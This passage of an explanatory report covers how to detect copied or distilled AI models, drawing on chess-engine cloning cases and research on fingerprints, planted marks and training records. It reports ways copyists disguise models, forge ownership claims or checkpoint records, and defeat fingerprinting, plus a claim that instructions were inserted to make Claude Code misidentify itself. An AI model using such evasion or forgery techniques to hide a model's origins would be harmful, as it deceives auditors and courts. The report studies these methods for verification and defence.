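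How strongly a wrong name suggests distillation depends on how often independent models make the same mistake. If, to use invented figures, 30 per cent of distilled models and 10 per cent of independent models sometimes gave the teacher's name as their own, the mistake would be only three times as likely with distillation as without. The wrong name also would not show who collected the teacher's answers, because the developer might have downloaded someone else's dataset.

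When a model gives its correct name, that proves just as little, because a developer can teach a model its name with a small set of examples or put the name in a hidden instruction. The three agencies reported that MiniMax inserted instructions to try to make Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product.

### Testing the finished model

A test for distillation has to distinguish a model trained on Claude's answers from one that only learned from the same web pages as Claude. The query tests in the previous section were designed to find shared weights, and shared data can cause false matches, as it did with the two separately trained Pythia models. An error rate for a distillation test therefore means little unless the control models include some trained on similar data but not on the teacher model's answers.

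Comparing successive versions of the suspect would help, as it did with chess engines. In an invented example, a company's new model agrees with the alleged teacher on 58 per cent of prompts, up from 50 per cent for its previous model. Over the same period, agreement between independent models and the teacher rises by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The suspect's rise of 8 points is therefore only 1.5 standard deviations above their average. Comparing the suspect with independent models in this way would partly allow for the growing amount of AI-written text on the web.

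The training-order test by Kuditipudi and colleagues could in principle avoid the problem, because ordinary web pages do not reveal the order of the teacher's training data. But any trace of that order that passed through the teacher's answers would probably be very faint. If distillation left a correlation of 0.0005, half the lowest typical figure for fine-tuned copies, the examiner would need about 100 million passages to get a result five standard deviations from zero.

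A provider with logs of the suspicious accounts could carry out a more direct test, as long as the suspect model's token probabilities are available:

1. For each logged prompt, take the answer that the account received.
2. Have the same version of the teacher, with the same settings, write a second answer and keep it private.
3. Check which answer the suspect model finds more probable.

If the suspect never learned from the logged answers, both answers are random draws from the same teacher, and each should win about half the time. With n separate prompts and a share s won by the logged answers,

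z = 2√n(s − 0.5).

If the logged answers won 51 per cent of 100,000 comparisons, z would be about 6.3 and the p-value about 10⁻¹⁰. General similarity to the teacher would not produce this result, because it would raise the probability of both answers equally.

The test would fail if the company had rewritten the answers or used only grades. It could also wrongly implicate a developer who had innocently collected the logged answers after someone posted them online. Because the accuser holds the logs, an outsider would need assurance that the accuser had not changed or selected them after seeing the suspect's probabilities. If Moonshot publishes K3's weights as planned, at least anyone could check the probabilities.

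### Contracts, copyright and trade secrets

A provider's simplest legal argument is breach of its terms of service. Anthropic says the accounts violated its terms and regional restrictions. A provider can prove a breach from account records, whether or not anyone used the answers to train a finished model. But a contract normally binds only the parties to it. If a company bought access through a reseller, the provider first has to connect the company to the accounts. People who later download the student model have not agreed to the provider's terms.

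Copyright is a weaker basis. Shen quoted several experts who said that a model's output is not copyrighted, and US law generally requires a human author. In Corbit's discussion, a participant posting as chrisw made much the same argument about chess in 2020, writing that "chess engines do not own their output". Even if some answers were protected, copyright would cover their wording, not the general skill a student model learns from them. Siewicz made the same distinction between an engine's code and its algorithm.

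Trade secret law could apply to how the answers were obtained. In the United States, it protects valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and it prohibits obtaining that information by improper means, including misrepresentation. Using fake accounts might count as misrepresentation. But the law allows reverse engineering, and answers are hard to call secret when any paying customer can get them. Anthropic would have a better argument about Claude's hidden reasoning, which it says Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct.

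Governments can also act without a contract or trade-secret lawsuit. SiliconANGLE reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions against Chinese developers if proof emerged that they had copied American models. Export controls are less suitable. As Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June, existing controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Controlling the export of weights would not close this gap, because the weights never leave the provider's computers during distillation. Anthropic argues that restricting advanced chips still helps, since a company needs them both to train its own models and to distil someone else's at scale.

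## How copies are disguised

A distilled model contains none of its teacher's weights. Other copies start from someone else's code or weights, but later changes make the link harder to prove. Many of these changes have ordinary purposes, such as making a model cheaper to run, so an examiner can't treat them as signs of bad faith.

### Strelka, Rybka and Fruit

The chess engine Strelka appeared in May 2007 and soon turned out to give the same analysis as Rybka 1.0 Beta in various positions. Van den Herik and colleagues report that its author, who used the name Jury Osipov, said he had based it on Fruit, not Rybka.

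Osipov released the source code of Strelka 2.0 in January 2008. Rajlich read it and wrote that large parts had started as a decompiled Rybka 1.0, that is, source code reconstructed from the compiled program. In his statement, preserved in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claims that Strelka is Rybka*, he noted that the two programs represented the board identically and shared identical data tables. Strelka's code also contained unexplained numbers and generic names such as "PassedPawnValue0", which suggested to Rajlich that Osipov did not fully understand what he had copied.

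According to Rajlich, earlier versions of Strelka masked the values in the copied tables, and Osipov also added evaluation terms and changed the search. Rajlich expected these additions and changes to alter the engine's style of play. A programmer in the forum thread *strelka 2.0* compared the source code with Rybka's machine instructions and found far fewer differences, but agreed with Rajlich that the code came from Rybka. Strelka and Rybka were still among the outliers in Hair's comparison of engines' moves, so the changes did not hide the relationship there either.

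Mark Lefler, who later helped run the ICGA's investigation, said Osipov had also used correlation analysis to match Rybka's behaviour. In *Sensational! Y.Ossipov talking about STRELKA*, Lefler had no objection to this but called copying the tables theft.

Letouzey described Strelka as a rewrite of Fruit, similar to a translation, and found many constants and function names in version 2.0 that were identical to Fruit's. Rajlich claimed Strelka as his own. Both descriptions could be true if Rybka itself came from Fruit. Letouzey pointed to this implication in 2011, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki, Rajlich's claim raised further suspicions about Rybka's origins.

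Strelka's similarity to Fruit doesn't show how similar Rybka was to Fruit. Compiled programs normally don't keep function names, so Osipov probably took Strelka's from Fruit's published source code. He may also have used other parts of Fruit to fill in whatever he could not reconstruct from Rybka. The ICGA's investigators therefore had to examine Rybka itself.

### Rybka's altered search display

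While an engine searches, it normally displays its search depth, the number of positions examined and the predicted line of play. In July 2007 the forum thread *What Strelka tells about Rybka's nodecount and depth* compared the displays of Rybka 1.0 Beta and Strelka 1.8 for the same position. After five seconds both engines ranked the same bishop move best, with the same score of +0.73. Rybka displayed a depth of 13 and 1.3 million positions, while Strelka displayed 15 and 11.7 million. Both predicted the same ten moves, but Strelka displayed eight more after them.

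Christophe Théron, the author of Chess Tiger, explained why a programmer might do this. An engine's score for a line is its evaluation of the last position, so hiding the end of the line makes the evaluation function harder to study. Reporting a low position count makes the search harder to understand. It also makes the engine look slow, which Théron said was generally popular. Participants disagreed about whether Rybka subtracted two or three from the depth, partly because they had looked at different versions.

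Larry Kaufman, who later joined the Rybka team, defended the depth figure but could not justify the low position count. In *Question to Larry Kaufman about Rybka*, a thread by metax, he wrote that Rybka skipped far more moves in the last three steps of its search than other programs did, and that this justified leaving those steps out of the depth figure. Gian-Carlo Pascutto objected that Kaufman had no way of knowing how rival commercial engines searched.

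Rybka's altered display is weak evidence that Rajlich copied Fruit, because the author of an original commercial engine also has reasons to hide how it works. The altered display interfered with tests that relied on Rybka's reported search depth, such as Schröder's, but examiners could still record the engine's moves and read its machine code.

### Rearranged weights

Reordering an AI model's units, or rescaling its weights so that the changes cancel out, can defeat a direct comparison of weights but doesn't affect tests of the model's answers.

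Tests of internal activity also hold up well. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) run two models on the same texts and find 64 groups of units in each model that tend to be active together. They correlate each group's activity with that of every group in the other model and use the highest of the 4,096 average correlations as the score. After reordering and rescaling, all the models they tested scored at least 0.98 against their originals. CKA, the measure that REEF uses, stayed at 1.00.

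### Smaller and larger copies

Liu, Ning and colleagues also used four pruning methods to remove half the weights from two models. The pruned models scored between 0.50 and 0.97 against their originals, while the highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.38. CKA was less reliable and fell to 0.28 and 0.001 with one method.

Enlargement is harder to detect. Upstage openly built SOLAR-10.7B by expanding Mistral 7B from 32 layers to 48 and training the result further. The two models scored 0.57 on the new test but only 0.32 on CKA. CKA gave 0.91 for the unrelated ChatGLM2 and Llama 3, so any threshold low enough to flag SOLAR would have flagged that pair too. SOLAR's further training is a more likely cause of CKA's failure than the extra layers alone, because CKA gave 0.99 for another enlarged version of Mistral 7B.

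At a score of 0.57, the test can't distinguish an enlarged copy from another model in the same series, since Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which Alibaba released separately, scored 0.58. The study also included only seven unrelated pairs, too few to show how often an independent rival would score above 0.5.

### Further training and merging

Fine-tuned relatives of Llama 2 scored between 0.60 and 0.96 in the same study. Vicuna scored lowest after only 370 million tokens of further training, while CodeLlama scored 0.92 after 500 billion. A low score therefore doesn't indicate how much further training a model has received.

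Further training more clearly weakens evidence from a model's answers. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) add text to multiple-choice questions to push the source model towards an answer it would otherwise be unlikely to give, then count how often a suspect model gives that answer. Averages for the four source models ranged from 43 to 68 per cent among derived models and from 10 to 31 per cent among independent ones.

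Planted marks, which are responses a developer trains into a model before release, vary widely in durability. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) compares three designs after further training on French conversations. One older design disappeared from all three models tested and another disappeared from two, while the new design still worked every time.

Merging models dilutes a planted mark. In *FPEdit* (2025), the mark worked at least 99 per cent of the time when the marked model made up 80 per cent or more of the mixture, but only 58 per cent of the time when it made up 70 per cent.

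Two other merging results are better, but they come from easier tests. Wu and colleagues could tell derived models from independent ones at every mixing ratio, but they had mixed Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba made from it, so every mixture contained only close relatives. Liu, Ning and colleagues found scores of 0.84 to 0.96 between a merged model and its three parents. All three descend from Mistral 7B, so a high score for one of them does not prove that it contributed anything.

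### What the host can change

If an examiner can only send a model questions and read its replies, the company running it can add hidden instructions, reword the questions or filter the replies. In the comparison of three planted marks, rewording the replies eliminated one mark, an older design, on every model. Wu and colleagues found that rewording the questions weakened all four query methods they tested.

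They also tried their method through OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives access to many models. The source model gave the expected answer to 29 per cent of the questions, compared with 12 per cent for the closest of three independent models. They used about 20 questions, so this gap could easily be due to chance.

Test questions also lose their value once the host knows them. In the same study, exposed questions could stop working completely, while those kept private mostly remained useful. *iSeal* (2025) points out that a legal dispute may itself reveal the questions. An examiner should therefore hold some back for a second test.

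The table combines these results with the earlier weight comparisons by Thakur and Khoury and by Zhu and colleagues.

| Change | Direct weight comparison | Internal activity | Answers | Planted marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering or rescaling | Can fail | Survived | Unaffected | Unaffected if the mark is in the answers |
| Pruning | Survived if the shape stayed the same | New test survived; CKA failed with one method | Usually survived | Mostly survived removal of up to 20 per cent |
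| Enlargement | Usually impossible | New test gave a moderate score; CKA missed SOLAR | No result | No result |
| Further training | Weaker, but survived | Survived | Weaker, but usually survived | Depended on the design |
| Merging | Partial match with each parent | Survived among related models | Survived among related models | Weaker as the marked share fell |
| Filtering by the host | Unaffected | Unaffected | Weaker | Depended on the design |

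### Forged claims of ownership

An accuser can cheat too. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes a false claim attack, in which a dishonest developer registers test samples that someone else's independent model will also pass. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 16 methods of proving ownership and tested several well-known ones, all of which were vulnerable to false claims. In one test, the researchers falsely claimed ownership of a model behind Amazon's image-recognition service. The experiments used image classifiers, so the success rate may differ for language models, but any method that lets the accuser choose the test samples carries a similar risk.

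One defence is for the developer to commit to the test in advance by depositing a cryptographic digest of its model and test questions, with a secure timestamp, before the disputed model appears. The digest reveals neither the model nor the questions, but a judge can later use it to check that the developer has not changed them. This prevents an accuser from designing the test around a suspect model. The same precaution would make the training-order test harder to rig.

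Requiring a timestamp isn't enough to prevent false claims. Liu, Zhang and colleagues made false claims that succeeded under this rule by preparing, in advance, test samples that many independent models would get wrong in the same way. A neutral examiner can catch this by running the deposited samples on independent models that the accuser did not choose. If those models also test as copies, the test can't identify copies.

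The judge also needs to set the pass mark before receiving any claim. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe two extremes. A low pass mark, set at the highest score among several independent models, catches most copies but makes it easy for false claims to succeed. A high one, set at the lowest score among known copies, protects independent developers but lets altered copies go undetected. They consider an average of the two groups' scores the most sensible choice in practice.

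An earlier release date does not prove originality either. When Rajlich claimed Strelka as his own, he could show that Rybka 1.0 Beta was older, but Fruit 2.1 was older than both.

### What a disguise costs

Reordering weights costs almost nothing and leaves performance unchanged, but it defeats only the simpler comparisons. Quantization saves money. Heavy pruning can damage a model. Enlarging a model makes it more expensive to run and usually requires further training. Training a copy enough to remove the traces of the original is expensive. Llemma was made from Llama 2 through two rounds of heavy further training, first by Meta and then by Llemma's own developers, yet weight tests still linked the two models. A host that filters or rewords answers pays for the extra computation and may make good answers worse.

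Distilling the source into a new model removes all evidence from the weights, but the copyist has to pay for training and so loses the main advantage of copying, which is getting finished weights for free. Some evidence may remain in the new model's answers. Wu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on 2,472 answers from Mistral 7B, and its fingerprint score rose from 0.31 to 0.88. They tested only one student model, and its training questions and the fingerprint questions were in the style of the same exam, so the result may not apply to distillation in general.

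A copyist can sometimes disguise a model without making it much worse. Nasery, Contente and colleagues defeated ten published fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models highly useful (*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, 2025). Designers have mostly tested their methods against ordinary changes to a model. For many methods, the main robustness test has been further fine-tuning, according to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025).

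This matters when a test finds no match. If m is the share of copies that the test misses, f its false positive rate and π the probability of copying before the test, then

P(copy | no match) = mπ / (mπ + (1 − f)(1 − π)).

Stemma, the multiple-choice test by Zhang and colleagues, missed 12.2 per cent of related pairs at a 1 per cent false positive rate. If a suspect model is equally likely to be a copy or independent before the test, a negative result at those rates lowers the probability of copying from 50 to 11 per cent. If a disguise raised the miss rate to 70 per cent, the probability would fall only to 41 per cent. Examiners seldom know the miss rate for deliberately disguised copies, so a developer who wants to prove independence needs other evidence, such as records of training from random weights.

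## Records, planted marks and powers of inspection

A developer can best answer an accusation of copying with records it kept beforehand. Organisers and regulators can require developers to keep such records and show them on request. Chess organisers tightened their rules on such records after disqualifying several programs, one of which turned out to be original.

### Quickstep, List and Lion++

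Quickstep was unknown before the 1989 microcomputer championship in Portorož, where it won its first four games. Its operator, a Mr Langer, kept the screen covered. *How to Cheat at Chess* (Lawson, 1989) describes how the team behind Mephisto, the reigning champion, glimpsed the screen during their game against Quickstep. Mephisto's programmer, Richard Lang, then entered the position into the previous year's model, the Almeria. The two displays showed the same search depths, predicted moves and punctuation. Both also put one pawn move 26th in a list of 54. The order in which a program lists moves is largely arbitrary, so this match was better evidence than a shared good move.

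The tournament directors questioned Langer until four in the morning. They told him that Lang had hidden a code in every Almeria, a sequence of keys that would display Mephisto's copyright sign. They said they would consider Langer innocent if Lang could not produce the sign on Quickstep. Langer refused the test. According to a member of the Mephisto team quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Quickstep*, Langer also did not show his source code, and almost all of Quickstep's moves matched an Almeria's. The directors disqualified him. Van den Herik and colleagues date the disqualification to after four rounds, but the wiki reproduces games that Quickstep played in rounds 6 and 7.

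Nobody pressed the keys, so the hidden code never became evidence. The offer to Langer was generous, because a copyist might have found and removed the code.

The case of List shows how little a refusal to show source code can prove. At the 2003 world championship in Graz, a competitor complained that List was based on Crafty. The evidence was circumstantial and concerned two older versions, so the organisers asked to see the current source code. List's author, Fritz Reul, was in Germany for a mathematics examination. According to the ICGA's statement, published in ChessBase's *ICGA disqualifies chess program 'List'* (2003), the organisers said he could bring the code, email it or send it through a colleague, and promised to keep it confidential. After he refused, they offered to inspect it in his presence the following week. He let the deadline pass, and the ICGA disqualified List and banned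 him until June 2006.

Reul later submitted his code to an ICGA-approved expert, who found no copying and some new ideas. The ICGA lifted the ban, according to notices that BB+ reprinted in *pre-Rybka discussions on "cloning" Fruit*. A participant in that discussion asked whether the ICGA should penalise groundless accusations. Hyatt replied that the organisers would have settled the matter quickly and quietly if Reul had responded.

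An organiser probably has to penalise entrants who refuse inspection, since otherwise every copyist would refuse. But the announcement should make clear that the offence is refusal. ChessBase's summary instead said that Reul had "failed to prove otherwise", which left readers to assume that List was a copy.

In 2006 two experts, Yngvi Björnsson and Jonathan Schaeffer, inspected Lion++, and its programmers did not deny to them that its code resembled Fruit's. A second examiner makes it less likely that one person's mistake will decide a case, but can't make a vague rule clear. In an editorial for the ICGA's journal, van den Herik wrote that he had consulted Geurt Gijssen, an experienced arbiter of human chess, about the rule's phrase "close derivatives". Gijssen pointed out that if "close" meant more than 80 per cent, the rule should say so.

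### What the ICGA has required since 2013

The version of Rule 2 that applied to all three programs already let the tournament director demand a listing of the code. Under the 2013 revision, reprinted by van den Herik and colleagues, the director may ask for the code listing, data and a working copy of the program before or during the tournament. The director may test the program for similarity and send the listing to experts, but must take all reasonable steps to keep both confidential. Developers must keep their source code for at least a year after the event.

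A year is a short time to require developers to keep their source code. The complaint about Rybka reached the ICGA in March 2011 and concerned championships going back to 2006, but by then the new rule would have required Rajlich to keep the source code only of his 2010 entry. The programmers who complained had proposed that the ICGA itself store every competing program, which would have been safer because a developer who keeps the only copy can alter it.

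The ICGA also began to announce entrants in advance. For the 2013 championship, it planned to send applicants the full list of programs just after 1 April. They could object to any program until 15 April, but had to give detailed reasons or evidence. The ICGA expected competitors to know each other's programs well enough to spot undeclared copies. Requiring reasons matters because competitors also have an interest in excluding each other. A government that funds AI models could use the same procedure, publishing the candidates some weeks before it evaluates them.

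### How a training record shows a random start

An AI model's equivalent of stored source code is a record of how its weights developed. Upstage used training logs and checkpoints to defend itself against the claim that it had copied GLM.

The log of the training loss is the simplest part. A network with random weights gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a probability of roughly 1/V, so the loss starts at about

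−log(1/V) = log V.

A model trained from random weights with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens starts with a loss of about 11.5. A copied model normally starts much lower, but one with a new tokenizer and new embeddings may also start high. Its loss would then probably fall unusually fast because its other layers are already trained.

Anyone can invent a list of loss figures, so checkpoints are better evidence. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a way to check them. The developer saves the weights every k steps, together with the data and settings used in between. The examiner then takes the following steps:

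1. Load one checkpoint, W(t).
2. Repeat the next k training steps with the recorded data, which gives W′(t+k).
3. Compare the result with the developer's own next checkpoint, W(t+k).
4. Accept the step if the distance between the two is below a limit δ.

The limit can't be zero, because graphics processors introduce small random differences and no two runs match exactly.

### Forged records

Someone who has only a finished model can exploit that tolerance by inventing a series of checkpoints leading up to it, each so close to the last that the distance stays below δ. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that an earlier version of this attack worked only if the forger could choose a long interval between checkpoints. Their own attacks worked under different settings and needed a fraction of the computation. They also showed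 that an examiner who saves time by repeating only the largest changes lets the forger decide which steps get checked. They concluded that a provably secure version of the method will require a better understanding of how training works.

In a dispute about derivation, the initial weights matter most, because a copyist could present trained weights as the random start. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) therefore proposes that the examiner test whether the first checkpoint looks random, but such tests are loose enough for a forger to exploit.

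Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, remove the developer's choice instead. The developer calculates a digest H of every item of training data and combines them into the random seed:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r),

where r is a number that the developer may choose. A public formula turns s into both the starting weights and the order of the data. The examiner can repeat the calculation and check that the first checkpoint matches. Changing a single character of the data changes everything. The developer can still try about 4.3 billion values of r, but that is far too few to find a start close to a particular trained model.

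A copyist could also start honestly and switch to someone else's weights later. To detect this, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model fits data it has just seen unusually well. For a data item d and checkpoint W they calculate

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen data − loss on d.

In a genuine record, M is on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, then slowly declines. If the later checkpoints come from another run, the traces of earlier data disappear abruptly. The table shows the proposed checks against four kinds of forgery.

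| Forgery | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Trained weights presented as a random start | Recalculating the start from the seed |
| Two runs joined together | An unusually large change in the weights; no trace of earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | No special fit to the data supposedly just used |
| Extra training data left out of the record | Repeating the affected part of training |

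The experiments covered the last three. Most used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and the largest model had about a billion. The effect was stronger in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training. Choi and colleagues describe their checks as a first proposal and expect new attacks.

The checks can miss a small amount of unreported data. The seed method also does not work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance, and developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in the later stages of training. This limit matters less for a claim that a model started from random weights, since the developer can document the earlier stages separately.

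### What checking costs

Choi and colleagues estimate that their new checks take 1.3 per cent of the original computation if the examiner samples 1 per cent of the data. For a training run that cost $10 million, that would be about $130,000. Repeating parts of the training takes much more computation. Their main GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so repeating one took about 5.6 per cent of the original computation. If a forger had joined two runs in one segment, an examiner who repeated two segments at random would have a one in nine chance of picking it. The new checks are therefore useful mainly for choosing which segments to repeat.

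Storing checkpoints also takes a lot of space. One checkpoint of a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and the data needed to resume training adds more. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage needed by recording one digest for all the checkpoints of an epoch, a full pass over the data, and keeping only the segments later drawn for checking. The developer still has to store one epoch at a time, so the saving is small for a large language model trained on most of its data only once.

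Newer systems record the evidence during training. *Training Witnesses* (2026) did this for models with 100 million to 2 billion weights and describes the overheads as practical. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) has the developer sign statements about the data, code and logs, and ties those statements to a digest of the exact model file. A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement may still be false.

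All these methods require preparation. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that developers commit to their settings and data at the start of training. A developer who did not can still show logs and checkpoints, but an examiner will have more reason to ask whether they are genuine.

### Planted marks

Lang's sequence of keys was an early planted mark. In a language model, the developer trains in a secret question and an answer that no other model is likely to give. Chain & Hash, which Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem published in 2024, works roughly as follows:

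1. The developer writes a set of secret questions and a list of possible answers.
2. A hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable number, picks the answer to each question.
3. The developer trains the model to give these answers, then releases it.
4. To test a suspect, the developer asks the questions and counts the expected answers.

With 256 possible answers, an independent model has at most about a 1 in 256 chance of giving the right one. For ten questions, the chance of three or more correct answers is about

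120 × (1/256)³ ≈ 0.000007,

or 1 in 140,000. The mark would still be useful if further training erased seven of the ten answers. It may erase all of them, as happened to two older designs in the comparison of planted marks after training on French conversations.

The design that survived in all three models uses a statistical pattern instead of fixed answers. In a common version of such a watermark, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the division changes with the preceding token. The developer trains the model to favour one half when it answers questions on a chosen subject. If g of T tokens come from the favoured half, then

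z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4).

A count of 560 out of 1,000 tokens gives a z of about 3.8, which an independent model would reach about once in 13,000 tests. The developer can lower the false positive rate by collecting more text.

That rate holds only if the developer chose the key before seeing the suspect's answers. Someone who tried 13,000 keys on the same text would expect one to pass by luck. The developer can rule this out by depositing a digest of the key before release, the same precaution used against forged claims of ownership. The deposit also records how many marks there were, so the developer can't report only the ones that worked.

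Wu and colleagues point out that planted marks don't help with a model that is already public, because nobody can add them to the copies in circulation. Marks are better suited to private distribution. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* recounts how an employee of one of Mistral's corporate partners leaked an internal model in January 2024. A developer who plants a different mark in each partner's copy can trace such a leak to its source.

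### What authorities can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers similar to a tournament director's. Under Article 91, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the model's technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The documentation covers the model's design, training process, data and computing power. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself, either because this information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

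Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet their duties under the Act. A provider that ignores a request or gives misleading information can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 does not mention weights, although "further appropriate technical means" could cover them. The more important limit is that these powers are meant for checking compliance with the Act, for example whether a company that retrained someone else's model has become a provider. The Commission has no duty to collect evidence for a developer who suspects a rival of copying.

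In the United States, a developer that suspects another model derives from its own normally has to sue before it can inspect the other company's files. The federal rules of civil procedure then let each side inspect, copy and test the other's electronic files, which can include weights and training logs. Subpoenas can also reach files held by outsiders, such as a cloud company. The judge can limit access to trade secrets to lawyers and independent experts. But the complaint has to be plausible before this inspection begins, so the developer still has to start with tests on published weights or a public service.

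US agencies can demand evidence without first filing a lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents, written answers and testimony when it investigates deceptive practices, which might include a false claim to have trained a model from scratch. The Commerce Department can subpoena records in export-control cases, and its rules require companies to keep records of controlled exports for five years. If a company refuses, the agency has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

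No general US rule requires developers to keep checkpoints. The duty to preserve evidence begins when a company should expect a lawsuit. If the company then deliberately destroys electronic records that nobody can replace, the judge may tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to it. A developer that deleted its checkpoints to save space before the duty began would not face that penalty.

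### When the developer is abroad

The AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A foreign provider normally has to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Providers of openly licensed models without systemic risk are exempt from this requirement and from most of the documentation requirements. Openly licensed models are also the easiest to copy, but an examiner can download their weights.

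US courts can order a foreign company to produce evidence if they have jurisdiction over it. In a 1987 case involving the French manufacturer Aérospatiale, the Supreme Court decided that courts don't have to try the slower Hague Evidence Convention procedure first. But the company's government may forbid it to comply. China's Data Security Law, for example, prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A judge should therefore ask whether a company was free to produce a missing record before drawing a conclusion from its absence.

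An authority that controls something the developer wants has the simpler option of withholding it unless the developer provides evidence. The ICGA had no legal power over Reul in Germany, but it could exclude him from its tournament. A ministry or government purchaser can likewise require training records as a condition of funding or a contract.

### Comparing two secret models

Sometimes neither side will show its weights to the other. They can still give them to a neutral examiner, as the parties agreed to do with code in the settlement over Stockfish's licence. Choi and colleagues suggest a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. An examination could proceed as follows:

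1. Each side deposits a digest of its weights before the examiner announces the tests.
2. Both load their models onto the isolated cluster, where the examiner checks them against the digests.
3. The examiner sends the same prompts to the suspect's file and to its public service, to make sure that the company has not submitted a different model.
4. The examiner runs the weight tests on the two models and on several independent controls.
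5. Only the scores and p-values leave the cluster.

The unit-matching test by Zhu and colleagues would suit this well because it still works if someone has reordered the units. The third step is the hardest because the examiner would need the service's full settings, including any hidden instructions and routing, as well as the weights.

A secret model may have no release date, so if it matches another model, digests or training records deposited earlier would have to establish which came first.

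Cryptography could eventually reduce the need to trust an examiner. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party proves that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights, proves that the training produced those weights, and later answers auditors' questions about them with further proofs. An auditor could ask, for example, how similar the weights are to those of another committed model. *ZKPROV* (2025) includes a proof that committed differences in the weights correctly link a base model to a later one, which could help a developer who wants to document an admitted derivation. But proving a whole training run is much harder than proving a single answer, and researchers are still trying to make it practical for modern networks.

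## Who judges, and how sure they must be

Someone has to decide what the test results prove and what penalty should follow, even if a neutral examiner runs the tests. In the Rybka case, the ICGA's own officers decided, on the advice of a volunteer panel that included some of Rybka's competitors.

### How the ICGA reached its verdict

Fabien Letouzey raised his concerns about Rybka in an open letter on 23 January 2011, and the ICGA began recruiting investigators the next month. On 1 March a group of chess programmers made a formal complaint. Riis said there were sixteen of them and Levy did not dispute it, but the version of their letter that van den Herik and colleagues reprinted has only fourteen names. Many of the signatories competed directly with Rybka. Ed Schröder also signed, although he later became one of the ICGA's leading critics.

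The ICGA appointed Robert Hyatt, Mark Lefler and Harvey Williamson as a secretariat to run the investigation. Hyatt had written Crafty, one of the two programs that the ICGA later found Rajlich had copied. Williamson belonged to the team behind Hiarcs, a rival engine. The secretariat and Levy decided who could join the panel, and 34 members were eligible to vote.

The ballot had two questions: whether the member had read all the evidence on the panel's private website, and whether Rybka had violated the tournament rules, especially Rule 2. Sixteen members answered yes to both, and the other eighteen did not vote. Neither question specified how sure a member had to be.

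This vote was only advisory. Five ICGA officers, including Levy and van den Herik, studied the secretariat's report and unanimously found Rajlich guilty. They all wanted to disqualify and ban him. Some preferred a ten-year ban, but a majority chose a lifetime ban. On 28 June 2011 Rybka lost its four world titles and a shared second place from 2006.

The evidence was thinner for the later titles. The ICGA told ChessBase that it had not analysed newer versions of Rybka extensively. It removed their titles because those versions could never have competed if it had discovered the earlier violations sooner. That may justify removing the titles, but it is not evidence that the newer versions contained Fruit's code. In a reply to Riis published by the ICGA, Levy also argued that Rajlich should have named Letouzey for as long as he kept developing the same engine, even if less and less of Fruit remained.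 On that view, ancestry counts however little of the original code is left, as it does for a heavily retrained AI model.

### Rivals on the panel

Riis called the panel a "crusading lynch mob". Levy answered that nobody would ignore an athlete's report of doping just because it came from a rival. He said that few people understand chess programs well enough to judge such a case, and that at most three of the sixteen voters were active competitors of Rajlich. Without those three, the vote would still have been thirteen to nil.

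Levy told ChessBase that courts often rely on people with a grudge for facts that others can verify. This is a good defence of accepting a rival's complaint, because the accusation can be true and others can check it. It is a weaker defence of the secretariat, because people with a grudge appear in court as witnesses, while Hyatt and Williamson also helped to choose the panel and wrote the report that the officers used.

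Van den Herik and colleagues define an independent judge as one without an objectively ascertainable conflict of interest. Hyatt was not independent by that definition, however fair he tried to be, because some of the allegations concerned his own program. They conclude that the process was fair, but two of the paper's four authors, van den Herik and Levy, had been among the five officers who decided the case.

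ChessBase, which sold Rybka and so was not neutral either, suggested that the ICGA could have used experts from outside computer chess. Levy insisted on chess expertise, but he named Mark Watkins and Wylie Garvin as active panel members who did not come from competitive chess programming. Their work suggests that the ICGA could have found at least some capable investigators with no stake in the result.

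Rajlich's supporters had little influence on the panel, partly through their own choices. Chris Whittington applied to join, and Levy favoured admitting him. When the secretariat asked Whittington to confirm his email address, he replied with phrases such as "occasional little hitler", and it turned him down for rudeness. It later invited him to reapply, but he declined. Schröder thought the secretariat had been stalling and cited an email in which Hyatt had written only "here we go". Hyatt explained in *FIDE Rules on ICGA* that he had meant to send those words to a university colleague. Schröder joined the panel and then asked to leave.

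Nobody therefore had the task of testing the case against Rajlich. Hyatt estimated that only about 15 of the 34 members took part. The 16 voters had read the same documents, so their agreement was weaker support for the case than 16 independent judgments would have been.

### Voting rules and secrecy

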